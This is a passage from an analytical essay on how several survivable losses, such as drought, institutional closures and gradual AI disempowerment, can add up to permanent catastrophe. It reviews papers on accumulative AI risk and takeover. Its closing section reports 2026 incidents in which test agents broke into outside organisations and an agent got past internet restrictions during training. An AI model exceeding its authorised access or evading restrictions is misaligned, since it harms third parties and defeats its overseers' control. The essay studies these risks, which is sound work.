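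So there is good evidence that the stresses coincided, and some that they interacted. But the tree rings also record three equally dry years in a row around 1494–1492 BC, and the Hittite kingdom lasted for almost three centuries after them. The earlier drought is less certain because fewer trees cover it. If it was as severe as the later one, drought alone was not enough to end Hittite rule, and something else must have changed. The kingdom had also survived plague, invasions and disputed successions. We would expect this pattern if several losses were tolerable separately but ruinous together, though it would also fit if the kingdom was weaker by 1200 BC for reasons that left no trace.

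The link between drought and the seaborne raiders whom historians call the Sea Peoples is weaker. Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues (2013), in *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*, studied pollen in a core from a salt lake in Cyprus and found that the landscape was unusually dry from about 1200 to 850 BC. They argue that drought caused famine and drove people to migrate and invade. But they had only three radiocarbon dates for the core, and none between about 1420 BC and AD 1220, so the date of the dry period there depends heavily on interpolation and on the match with other records. The Cyprus pollen series correlates at 0.63 with one from the Syrian coast, which is evidence that both places became dry at about the same time, but it doesn't explain why anyone attacked them. As Kaniewski and colleagues acknowledge, scholars still disagree about whether the Sea Peoples were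 a cause of the collapse or a result of it.

Much of what the region lost eventually came back. Smaller states that kept Hittite traditions survived in the southeast of the old empire and in northern Syria. Towns on the Syrian coast filled up again by the late ninth or eighth century BC, and states reappeared on Cyprus in the eighth. The Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries, then regained it by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. The losses ended the Hittite Empire, but humanity could endure them, partly because they did not reach everyone.

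### Losses that prevent other losses

One loss can also make another less likely. In Rausand's example, two machines expose each other to heat or vibration. When one breaks down, the other runs in better conditions and becomes less likely to fail. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis may sometimes dampen another, although they think crises that reinforce each other are more common. They criticize the World Economic Forum's maps partly for leaving out these protective links.

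A loss can also provoke a repair that helps elsewhere. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible. These chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so cutting them slowed global warming too. Scarcity can also prompt substitution. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, France built nuclear power stations and carmakers sold more efficient cars, both of which reduced dependence on oil.

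Manheim's own argument implies that some failures are useful, because frequent failures alert people to fragility while systems are still simple enough to fix. He worries that firms will invest just enough to make failures rare while systems grow more complex, so that the eventual failure is much larger. The idea that frequent failures can help fits the archaeological finding that populations with frequent downturns tended to recover better.

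If each of the five losses halved the chance of the next instead of doubling it, the probability of all five would drop from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 million. But someone who is 99% confident that losses have this protective effect, and gives a 1% probability to each loss doubling the chance of the next, should put the chance of all five at about 1 in 16,000. That is still six times higher than if the losses were certainly independent, and nearly all of it comes from the 1%. The conjunction objection therefore requires near certainty that losses don't reinforce one another, and showing that they are usually unrelated isn't enough.

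Which effect dominates probably depends on what people have lost. Governments could respond to the ozone hole because scientists were free to publish and diplomats could still negotiate. A society that has lost its press or its courts is less likely to notice and repair the next loss. So early losses might well provoke repair while later ones speed up the decline. A good record of recovering from single setbacks would therefore be weak evidence that a society could recover from several at once.

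### How to tell a cascade from a coincidence

To find out whether losses cluster, researchers would need to count how often each occurs alone and how often they occur together. Suppose two kinds of loss each strike a region in 10% of centuries. If they are independent, both should strike in 1% of centuries, and if one doubles the chance of the other, in 2%. A thousand centuries of regional records would therefore contain about ten centuries with both losses in the first case and about twenty in the second. The records must include regions that suffered one loss and did not collapse, since a sample of famous collapses would make almost any pair of losses look connected. Neighbouring regions share weather and enemies, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones.

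Clustering alone doesn't show whether one loss led to another, as in a cascade, or both had a common cause. One test would be to compare places with equally severe droughts. If raids were no more frequent where the government had fallen than where it had survived, the drought would be enough to explain why collapse and raids went together. A better test would use losses unrelated to rainfall, such as an earthquake or the death of a king without an heir. If famine and invasion follow such events unusually often, one loss is probably helping to cause the next.

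Timing matters as well, because a cause has to come before its effect. The Hittite drought is dated to within three years, which is remarkably precise. But the Egyptian inscription that lists the Hittites among the victims of the Sea Peoples dates from either 1188 or 1177 BC, depending on the chronology. Historians can also use process tracing, which Lawrence and colleagues recommend where controlled comparisons are impossible. This means looking for evidence of each step in the chain, such as a request for grain, a refusal, a cut in rations and the desertion of the soldiers who went hungry.

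We have only one world to study, so estimates of how worldwide losses interact will have to come from smaller societies. Those that survived may be the most informative. Karkemish, on the Euphrates, was still ruled by descendants of the Hittite royal family after Hattusa was empty. If its people went through the same three dry years but could irrigate from the river or had fuller granaries, that would be some evidence that hunger led people to abandon Hattusa.

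## Why each step may be accepted though the series is ruinous

Unlike the drought in Hattusa, many of the losses in a fail wall would happen only if people caused them, by closing a court, signing a treaty or giving up an old technology. People might still not stop before they ruined their own future, for two well-known reasons. A single decision-maker may accept a long series of small losses because the benefit of each step seems to outweigh the loss. Or many people may each cause a tiny part of a large loss that none of them could prevent alone. Clear thinking might be enough to prevent the first kind of failure, but the second can happen even when everyone involved thinks clearly.

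### A thousand steps for $10,000 each

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the standard example of a single decision-maker. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current increases so little from one setting to the next that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. At the start of each week he can try out different settings before the dial returns to its previous position, so he can find out in advance how setting 1,000 feels.

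Each week the self-torturer can earn $10,000 by turning a dial that increases his pain by an amount he won't notice, so he turns it. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and would give it all back to switch the device off. The pain doesn't have to be extreme at any one moment for this to make sense, because it will last for the rest of his life, as White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*.

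The man prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice counts such circular preferences as irrational, since no assignment of values to the settings could fit them all. Quinn thought the preferences were reasonable and the theory needed revising.

His solution was for the man to choose a sensible stopping point at the start, say setting 300, and keep to it unless he learns something new. At 300 he will still prefer 301, but he knew this when he made the plan, so the preference gives him no reason to abandon it.

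Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25 and actually stops at 26. He is richer than he planned to be and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what mistake he has made. White raises a different objection, that a man who never makes a plan and goes to 1,000 has surely gone wrong, though he has broken no plan. White therefore judges the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted one. This version is easier to apply to humanity, which has never planned how many permanent losses to accept.

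Tenenbaum and Raffman offer an explanation that doesn't need a plan. They compare the man to someone writing a book. She has to spend many hours writing, but no particular hour is necessary, and reading one more newspaper article would never prevent her from finishing. If she always reads one more article, though, she won't write the book. Her mistake is the whole pattern of choices, even if no single choice was a mistake. In the same way, someone who wants a life fairly free of pain must stop somewhere, and he may stop at any of many points even though he would gain by taking the next step. If he received the offer only once, he should take the money.

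Elson disputes this in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, arguing that it fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer too. He warns that such cases may just be examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, they give philosophers no special reason to rewrite the theory of rational choice.

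Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn's argument goes wrong earlier, because some of the steps do harm. They suppose that the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. Settings 0 and 1,000 feel plainly different, so somewhere between them there must be neighbouring settings to which he applies the same description at different rates, if only slightly. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. He should take this as evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, and eventually the extra pain he can expect will outweigh the money.

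Arithmetic supports them. If the man would pay more than $10 million to escape setting 1,000, and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step, then the average step does him more harm than its $10,000 payment makes up for. At least one step must therefore be a bad bargain, even if he can't feel which.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the setting on other occasions. They also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The tradeoff is the same for the tenth cigarette as for the first, so under the standard theory someone with stable preferences should smoke every cigarette or none. Yet smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible. Parents face much the same choice in deciding whether to leave a child out of the car seat for one short trip.

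Arntzenius and McCarthy's view seems more useful for fail walls. Measuring losses by expected value means giving every possible future a number, and preferences based on those numbers can't be circular. If accepting a series of losses does more harm than good overall, accepting at least one of them must do more harm than good. A decision-maker who knew the true harm would refuse that one. But decision-makers may not know the true harm, and it may fall on others.

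### A harm that nobody causes alone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their routine so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

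Parfit says that each torturer still acts as wrongly as he did when he had one victim. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, as Parfit believes, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is as large as before. If it can't, each torturer still knowingly belongs to a group that causes great suffering.

Parfit prefers to rely on the group, because judging each torturer by his own total is more controversial. To show why, he imagines a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes and only one torturer comes to work. This man turns every switch once. Many people think he does nothing wrong, since his act isn't part of a set that makes anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit is inclined to disagree with them.

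The losses in a fail wall can raise the same problem of responsibility. Suppose five governments each close one of the five routes by which people could correct a grave moral error. If one open route would have been enough, each government could have kept a good future possible by holding back, so none can claim that its act made no difference. If correction needed three open routes, each government could truthfully say that the other four closures would have prevented it anyway. Under Parfit's principle, they would all still be acting wrongly, but the principle applies only to those who know the relevant facts and expect enough others to act. Governments acting decades apart might meet neither condition.

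People may keep taking steps that together ruin them even when they know all the facts. Parfit describes fishermen on a large lake, each of whom can catch more fish over the next few seasons by not limiting his catch, whatever the others do. Each fisherman's choice costs each of the others only a trivial number of fish, so nobody thinks he is doing wrong. But because they all fish this way, after a few seasons they can't feed their children. They would have limited their catches if they had cared enough about one another and counted small harms to many people.

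The economist Alfred Kahn called failures of this kind "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name. His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, in New York State. Travellers usually drove, flew or took the bus, and relied on the train mainly in bad weather. Fares no longer covered its running costs, so the company ended the service, and the town lost its only link that was reliable in all weathers. Residents had decided how to travel one trip at a time, and nobody had ever asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway.

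This can happen even when a service is worth its cost, as an example with invented figures shows. If 20,000 residents would each pay $10 a year to have a train available in bad weather, its availability is worth $200,000 a year. If fares fall $150,000 short of the yearly running costs, the railway is worth keeping, but it will close because the company can charge only for journeys, not for availability. The routes in a joint failure are similar. People seldom use a spare route while the others are open, so its use is a poor guide to its value.

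Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the problem on a global scale. A "Type-2b vulnerability" exists when some level of technology gives a great many people reasons to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect would devastate civilisation. His example is a worse version of global warming, in which the planet was heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C, and fossil fuels were even cheaper and more plentiful. No driver or farmer could do much damage alone, but a car appeals to people with ordinary motives, unlike a weapon that only a fanatic would use.

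Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could probably recover from either, so a Type-2b vulnerability might produce only one of the tolerable losses in a fail wall. It could be a whole fail wall if its small harms together did permanent damage. Bostrom considers it an open question whether any technology would devastate civilisation by default, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none would.

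Competition can also remove the option of refusing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines the possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this is how farming spread. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland could support more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, even if they understood the whole process.

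According to Assadi, any of three things could stop competition from deciding the future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Separate states could coordinate closely enough to achieve the same thing.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals.

If competition is certain to decide the future when all three of these are missing, the chance that it decides the future is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if each has a 50% chance of existing given that the ones before it have failed, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are missing. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist, though he does not defend a particular figure.

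Competition seems weaker than this in the modern world. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules could probably make their economies more competitive. Assadi suspects that this relative freedom from competition is temporary. People now have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period have little time to spread before the next. If growth and invention eventually slow, both protections may disappear.

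An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad. Farming seems to have made life worse for many generations, but modern medicine and industry could hardly have developed without it. Competition therefore explains why people might be unable to refuse a change, but it doesn't determine whether the change is a loss.

### Where the puzzles and a fail wall differ

The self-torturer knows how many settings there are, can find out how the highest one feels, and knows another offer will come next week. People who face a fail wall can't try out the end of the series in advance. They may not know they are in a series, because the closing of a court, the sale of a newspaper and a new rule on emigration look like unrelated events.

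Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer with amnesia. He forgets the earlier steps, reasonably believes that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends up in agony, but he doesn't seem irrational. Telling him to plan would not help, because he doesn't know there is anything to plan for. Societies are better off because they keep records, but a minister deciding about a court will seldom have a list of the other ways people could correct the government's mistakes.

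The puzzle also leaves out the passing of generations. Suppose a thousand people take turns wearing the device for one week each. Each person turns it up by one setting, collects $10,000 and passes it on permanently. The early wearers feel almost nothing. The later ones are in pain from the moment they put it on, but turning the dial doesn't make their own week noticeably worse, so they have no selfish reason to refuse either. They could all know how the series ends and still complete it.

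In other ways the puzzles make the danger look greater than it is. The man in Quinn's puzzle can't turn the dial down, but societies can often reopen a court or repeal a law once they feel the harm. The man's steps are also too small to notice, whereas a fail wall with only a few losses must include at least one large step, which people could notice if they were looking.

### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to limit the total loss instead of testing each decision separately. Suppose a government rejects any measure that would permanently remove more than 5% of the future's remaining value. A hundred measures that each removed 4% would all pass, and together they would leave less than 2% of the original value. If the government instead capped the total loss at 20%, it would have to stop after the fifth measure.

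Such a cap requires some way to measure permanent losses to the value of the future, and people can misjudge even losses that are much easier to count. Canada set yearly limits on the catch of northern cod off Newfoundland, but in the 1980s its scientists overestimated how many fish were left, and in 1992 the government had to close the fishery.

A cap is also a plan, so it has the same weakness as Quinn's. Once a society reaches the limit, raising it to allow one more 4% loss will look no worse than the earlier steps. The US Congress has raised, extended or suspended its own limit on federal debt dozens of times since 1960. Sometimes it would be right to exceed a cap, as when giving up 5% of the future's value removes a 10% risk of extinction. A society could allow for this by accepting a new loss over the limit only if it also repaired an old one of similar size.

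Commitments that expire unless people renew them change what people compare. Suppose the self-torturer had to choose every six years between keeping his setting and going back to 0, which would mean returning the money. The first time, he would have to ask whether about $3 million was worth the pain of a setting a little above 300. He could easily feel the difference between that setting and 0, though he couldn't feel any of the steps that led to it.

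In practice, renewal can become a formality, or a step towards permanence. When Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the new provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates also weaken agreements that people need to last. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If it had lapsed, every country without nuclear weapons would have had to wonder what its neighbours would do next. Expiry dates therefore make most sense for arrangements that concentrate power or close off options, and less sense for promises not to do harm.

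Another approach is to leave most losses alone and protect the last few routes. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven grocery stores. He can walk past the first six, but then he must stop at the seventh. A joint failure has the same structure, so it is easier to deal with than the self-torturer's dial, where no setting is clearly the last acceptable one.

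But people may not know how many stores are left, or that all of them depend on the same dairy. Waiting until only one route is left is also risky, because when further closures are likely, most of the expected value has gone by then. It would be safer to start defending routes while two or three remain, and to pay for them out of a general tax, as with the Ithaca railway, since the people who use them in an ordinary year will never cover the cost.

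Refusing every small loss would be simpler, but it would also sacrifice a lot. If the self-torturer refuses the first step, he gives up $10,000 to avoid something he can't feel. Almost any new technology or law closes some option, so a society that never accepted a loss would have to stop changing. Bostrom thinks ending technological development altogether is hardly realistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

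Bostrom thinks that a world able to survive any dangerous invention would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance. A world authority could address a Type-2b vulnerability directly by making everyone stop at once, so that nobody lost out by stopping first. He doesn't claim that this settles whether such an authority would be desirable. He set his standard of devastation well short of existential catastrophe because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

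Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might judge that trade differently. Humanity could recover from the destruction of a region, but perhaps not from a permanent world government. As the Strong World Government example showed, repeatedly giving up freedom for good in exchange for safety can add up to a catastrophe. A world government that could stop a billion small harms could also close the courts, the press and the borders in a single decision, so it would be a common cause of losses that people hoped to keep separate. Assadi likewise warns that attempts to stop competition from deciding the future might fail or increase other risks.

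Governments have sometimes reached agreement without a world authority, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. But conditions were unusually favourable, because fairly few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes soon became available. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach on a technology that gave a country a military or economic advantage over others.

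## The argument applied to the gradual spread of AI

AI could give a country both an economic and a military advantage. It is also the subject of the most direct arguments that harms humanity could bear one at a time may add up to an existential catastrophe.

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a single takeover. In the best-known thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making paperclips, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

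She quotes a passage in which Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". This is only a choice of words, since people would have the same reasons to prevent such a combination under any name.

### From five harms to a blackout

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, after five kinds of harm have built up for years. She calls it MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and forgeries are so convincing that people can't trust a message from a friend. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

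Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people don't trust one another enough to restore order, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

To explain how this could happen, Kasirzadeh treats the world as a set of connected subsystems, mainly the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance starts in one subsystem, spreads along the connections, and grows through feedback. For example, a government may increase surveillance, provoke resistance, and respond with more surveillance. In the decisive scenario, one AI reaches every subsystem. In the accumulative scenario, different AI systems each disrupt a few subsystems, and their effects combine. As the damage builds, society becomes less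 able to correct itself, until it reaches a tipping point where even a modest shock can bring it down.

This is a joint failure, since a society with stable markets, trusted news and helpful neighbours would probably survive the same blackout. But some of the steps are large, as one would expect when a few losses do so much damage. Losing 40% of jobs would be a huge upheaval, and an attack on three continents would be a major shock.

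Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the tipping point is, and she leaves the choice of thresholds to other work. She says researchers still need to build models of the feedback loops and test them against historical data. Her scenario therefore shows how the harms might combine, without showing that they are likely to.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, but most economies were growing again within two years. A better reply might be the earlier point that a global collapse would leave nobody outside it to help rebuild.

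### Losing influence without a collapse

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an earlier version of the argument. He worried that AI would become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and that these goals would diverge from what people want. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would fix such problems for a while, but eventually the fixes would also depend on AI pursuing measurable goals. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society can no longer recover from many of them failing together.

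Kasirzadeh's scenario is closer to the bang, while *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to the whimper, which it calls gradual disempowerment. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. People may still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices will matter less. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't.

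In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their influence over economic decisions. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out, but AI could keep such a culture going. In politics, a government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used machines as soldiers would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

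*Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the output of AI models, compares such a government to states that live off oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that a tax on AI must become law before governments lose the incentive to pass it. It exaggerates in describing most people in these countries as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which is arguably a closer match for disempowerment than poverty is. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which is some support for setting up the right institutions early.

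Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Those who control the economy can pay for political campaigns and media. In a culture where people admire handing decisions to AI, voters are less likely to object. A state that ignores its citizens may stop protecting their property.

Reinforcement doesn't have to end in total loss, however. Suppose, as an illustration, that every point of influence people lose leads them to lose another g points elsewhere, which has the same effect in turn. If g is less than 1, an initial loss of L points grows to

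L + gL + g²L + … = L / (1 − g)

If humanity starts with 100 points and loses 10, the total loss is 20 points when g is 0.5, 50 when g is 0.8, and all 100 when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, any initial loss eventually grows to all 100 points. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that g is above zero, but nobody has measured it, and the danger depends on how close it is to 1.

### If AI does what people want

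In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't reinforce one another in a good direction, since people influence all three today. He argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or end with a few people in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

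His economic argument is that people who no longer earn wages can still own capital. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and aligned AI can invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, they may have to spend nearly everything on the computers they run on, because competition from new copies will keep their wages low. Governments can also tax whatever is left.

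Kulveit replied in the comments that this makes people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. A co-author compared a worker who loses her savings but can still earn a living with a pensioner who loses his pension and may starve. Wages and property are substitutes, so permanently losing wages might be tolerable by itself and still be part of a fail wall.

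The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in the leading AI companies. Other commenters pointed out that AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the wealth would go to the few humans who could invest.

Davidson also thinks that humans will continue to shape culture because they will be the ones paying for it. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn very little but influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems producing the culture. Human ownership may not help much if the owners are companies competing for attention, since people already make money from clickbait that does its readers no good.

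The disagreement about the state is partly about whom its AI would be aligned with. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control such people have. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or what it spends. Similarly, a government's AI might serve the government as an institution and leave its human leaders to sign whatever the AI produced. If the AI instead served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

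Another commenter pointed out that the history of the monarchy may not support Kulveit. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those two. If this history is the right analogy, disempowerment might look much more like an ordinary takeover. The commenter conceded that ideas probably mattered too, since writers who argued for giving the people more power persuaded some aristocrats.

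Another co-author of the paper argued that people might give up power even if AI did exactly what they asked. Someone might accept an offer of a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI would take over. If enough people accepted such offers, others might have to do the same to keep up. Davidson answered that people could instead hand power to AI that represented their interests. The other participant in the discussion thought that making AI safe would often make it less capable, so competitors would choose not to make it safe.

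Davidson's criticism matters less to the fail-wall question than it first seems to. If most people permanently lost their income and then their political voice, leaving a few hundred people in charge of the future, the result could still be an existential catastrophe, depending largely on what those few hundred people wanted. But his argument is a reason to think it less likely that everyone would lose power, and to pay more attention to who owns AI and who can stop its owners.

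### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens. A takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but a slow process would give people years to study it with AI's help. Fairly well-aligned AI could also do alignment research, which would produce better-aligned AI that could do better research. Slightly misaligned AI might therefore become better aligned before it did serious harm.

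He then tries to build the strongest case against his own view. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them. Companies find that truthful AI makes them look bad, so they stop offering it on some subjects. People come to believe that AI has a right to pursue its own aims, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. Eventually AI systems use more than 99% of resources for purposes worthless by human standards. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely. Culture often changes because older generations die, and in this future they might not.

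According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), visible emergencies would keep drawing a government's attention away from slow losses. It would send relief when an industry collapsed, for example, but do nothing about the steady decline in people's role in the economy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that harm from everyday use of AI can build up over many conversations, none of which clearly breaks a rule. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they aren't evidence that people would fail to notice such losses for decades.

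Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed recent criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the losses worse but omit feedback that would slow them. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with little opposition. In the past, people have often fought back. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

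Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. If some countries kept people in charge, they could help others restore human control, like the countries in the earlier example that never adopted the grave moral error. He even thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology exists.

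In the feedback model, resistance would lower g. If it lowered g from 0.9 to 0.6, the initial loss of 10 points would grow to 25 instead of 100. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and his examples are mixed. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and gradual disempowerment would remove that kind of leverage, so resistance might weaken when people most needed it.

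Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He also warns that a government might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, perhaps permanently. His main conclusion, that the future is unlikely to be as smooth as the scenarios suggest, seems right. But the losses in a fail wall don't have to accumulate smoothly, and a failed revolt could be one of them.

### A permanent loss or only a worse world

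People who hand a task to AI may still control it, just as a shop owner who hires a manager can still dismiss him. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes permanent disempowerment as requiring people to lose both meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic means of getting it back. It proposes rating human influence from 0 to 1 and separately assessing how likely the loss is to be permanent. This would distinguish a country whose citizens have temporarily lost most of their influence from one whose citizens can never recover it. The proposal doesn't specify how to count influence that a few people hold, or which decisions matter most.

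The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also cautions that losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades, but the internet still works. The report adds that researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms.

What people lose also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI exercises power over people; incapacitation, in which people become less able to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI determines humanity's future. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Someone who cares mainly about wellbeing might find this tolerable, while someone who values self-government might think most of what mattered had been lost.

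Davidson argues that handing control to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and keeping them in charge might be a grave mistake. This is a serious objection to treating every loss of human influence as a loss of value. But human influence also lets people correct mistakes, so a reversible handover would be much safer in case the AI turned out to have slightly wrong values.

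### How the case meets the five conditions

In the table, "supported" means that there is good evidence for a condition, or an argument that the main critics accept.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The losses combine to pass the threshold | Untested | The scenarios describe joint failures, but nobody has measured how strongly the losses interact or where the tipping point is. |
| A permanent loss can be tolerable | Disputed | People might live well without paid work if they kept their property and votes. They disagree about how bad it would be to lose control to well-aligned AI. |
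| The losses last long enough to coincide | Disputed | AI might help people repair the damage, or might weaken the institutions they need to repair it. |
| One loss makes others more likely, or they share a cause | Partly supported | AI that replaces human work could affect the economy, culture and the state at once. Whether the losses would then run out of control is untested. |
| People accept each loss or can't refuse it | Supported for early steps | AI is useful and competitors adopt it. Whether people would continue to accept losses as the harm became clear is disputed. |

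Early acceptance may not require AI to replace people outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. Suppose such a team writes reports faster than a person working alone, but the reports reflect the values of its human members less well. Employers may still prefer the team. Important work could then gradually come to reflect human values less, even if every report still had a person's name on it.

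### The incidents of 2026

Several security failures at AI companies in 2026 are a small test of how quickly people repair a loss of control. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

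Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

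The companies did respond. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). After the September incident, OpenAI paused much of its other work with its most capable models. It also shelved a model planned for release in October because, according to Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

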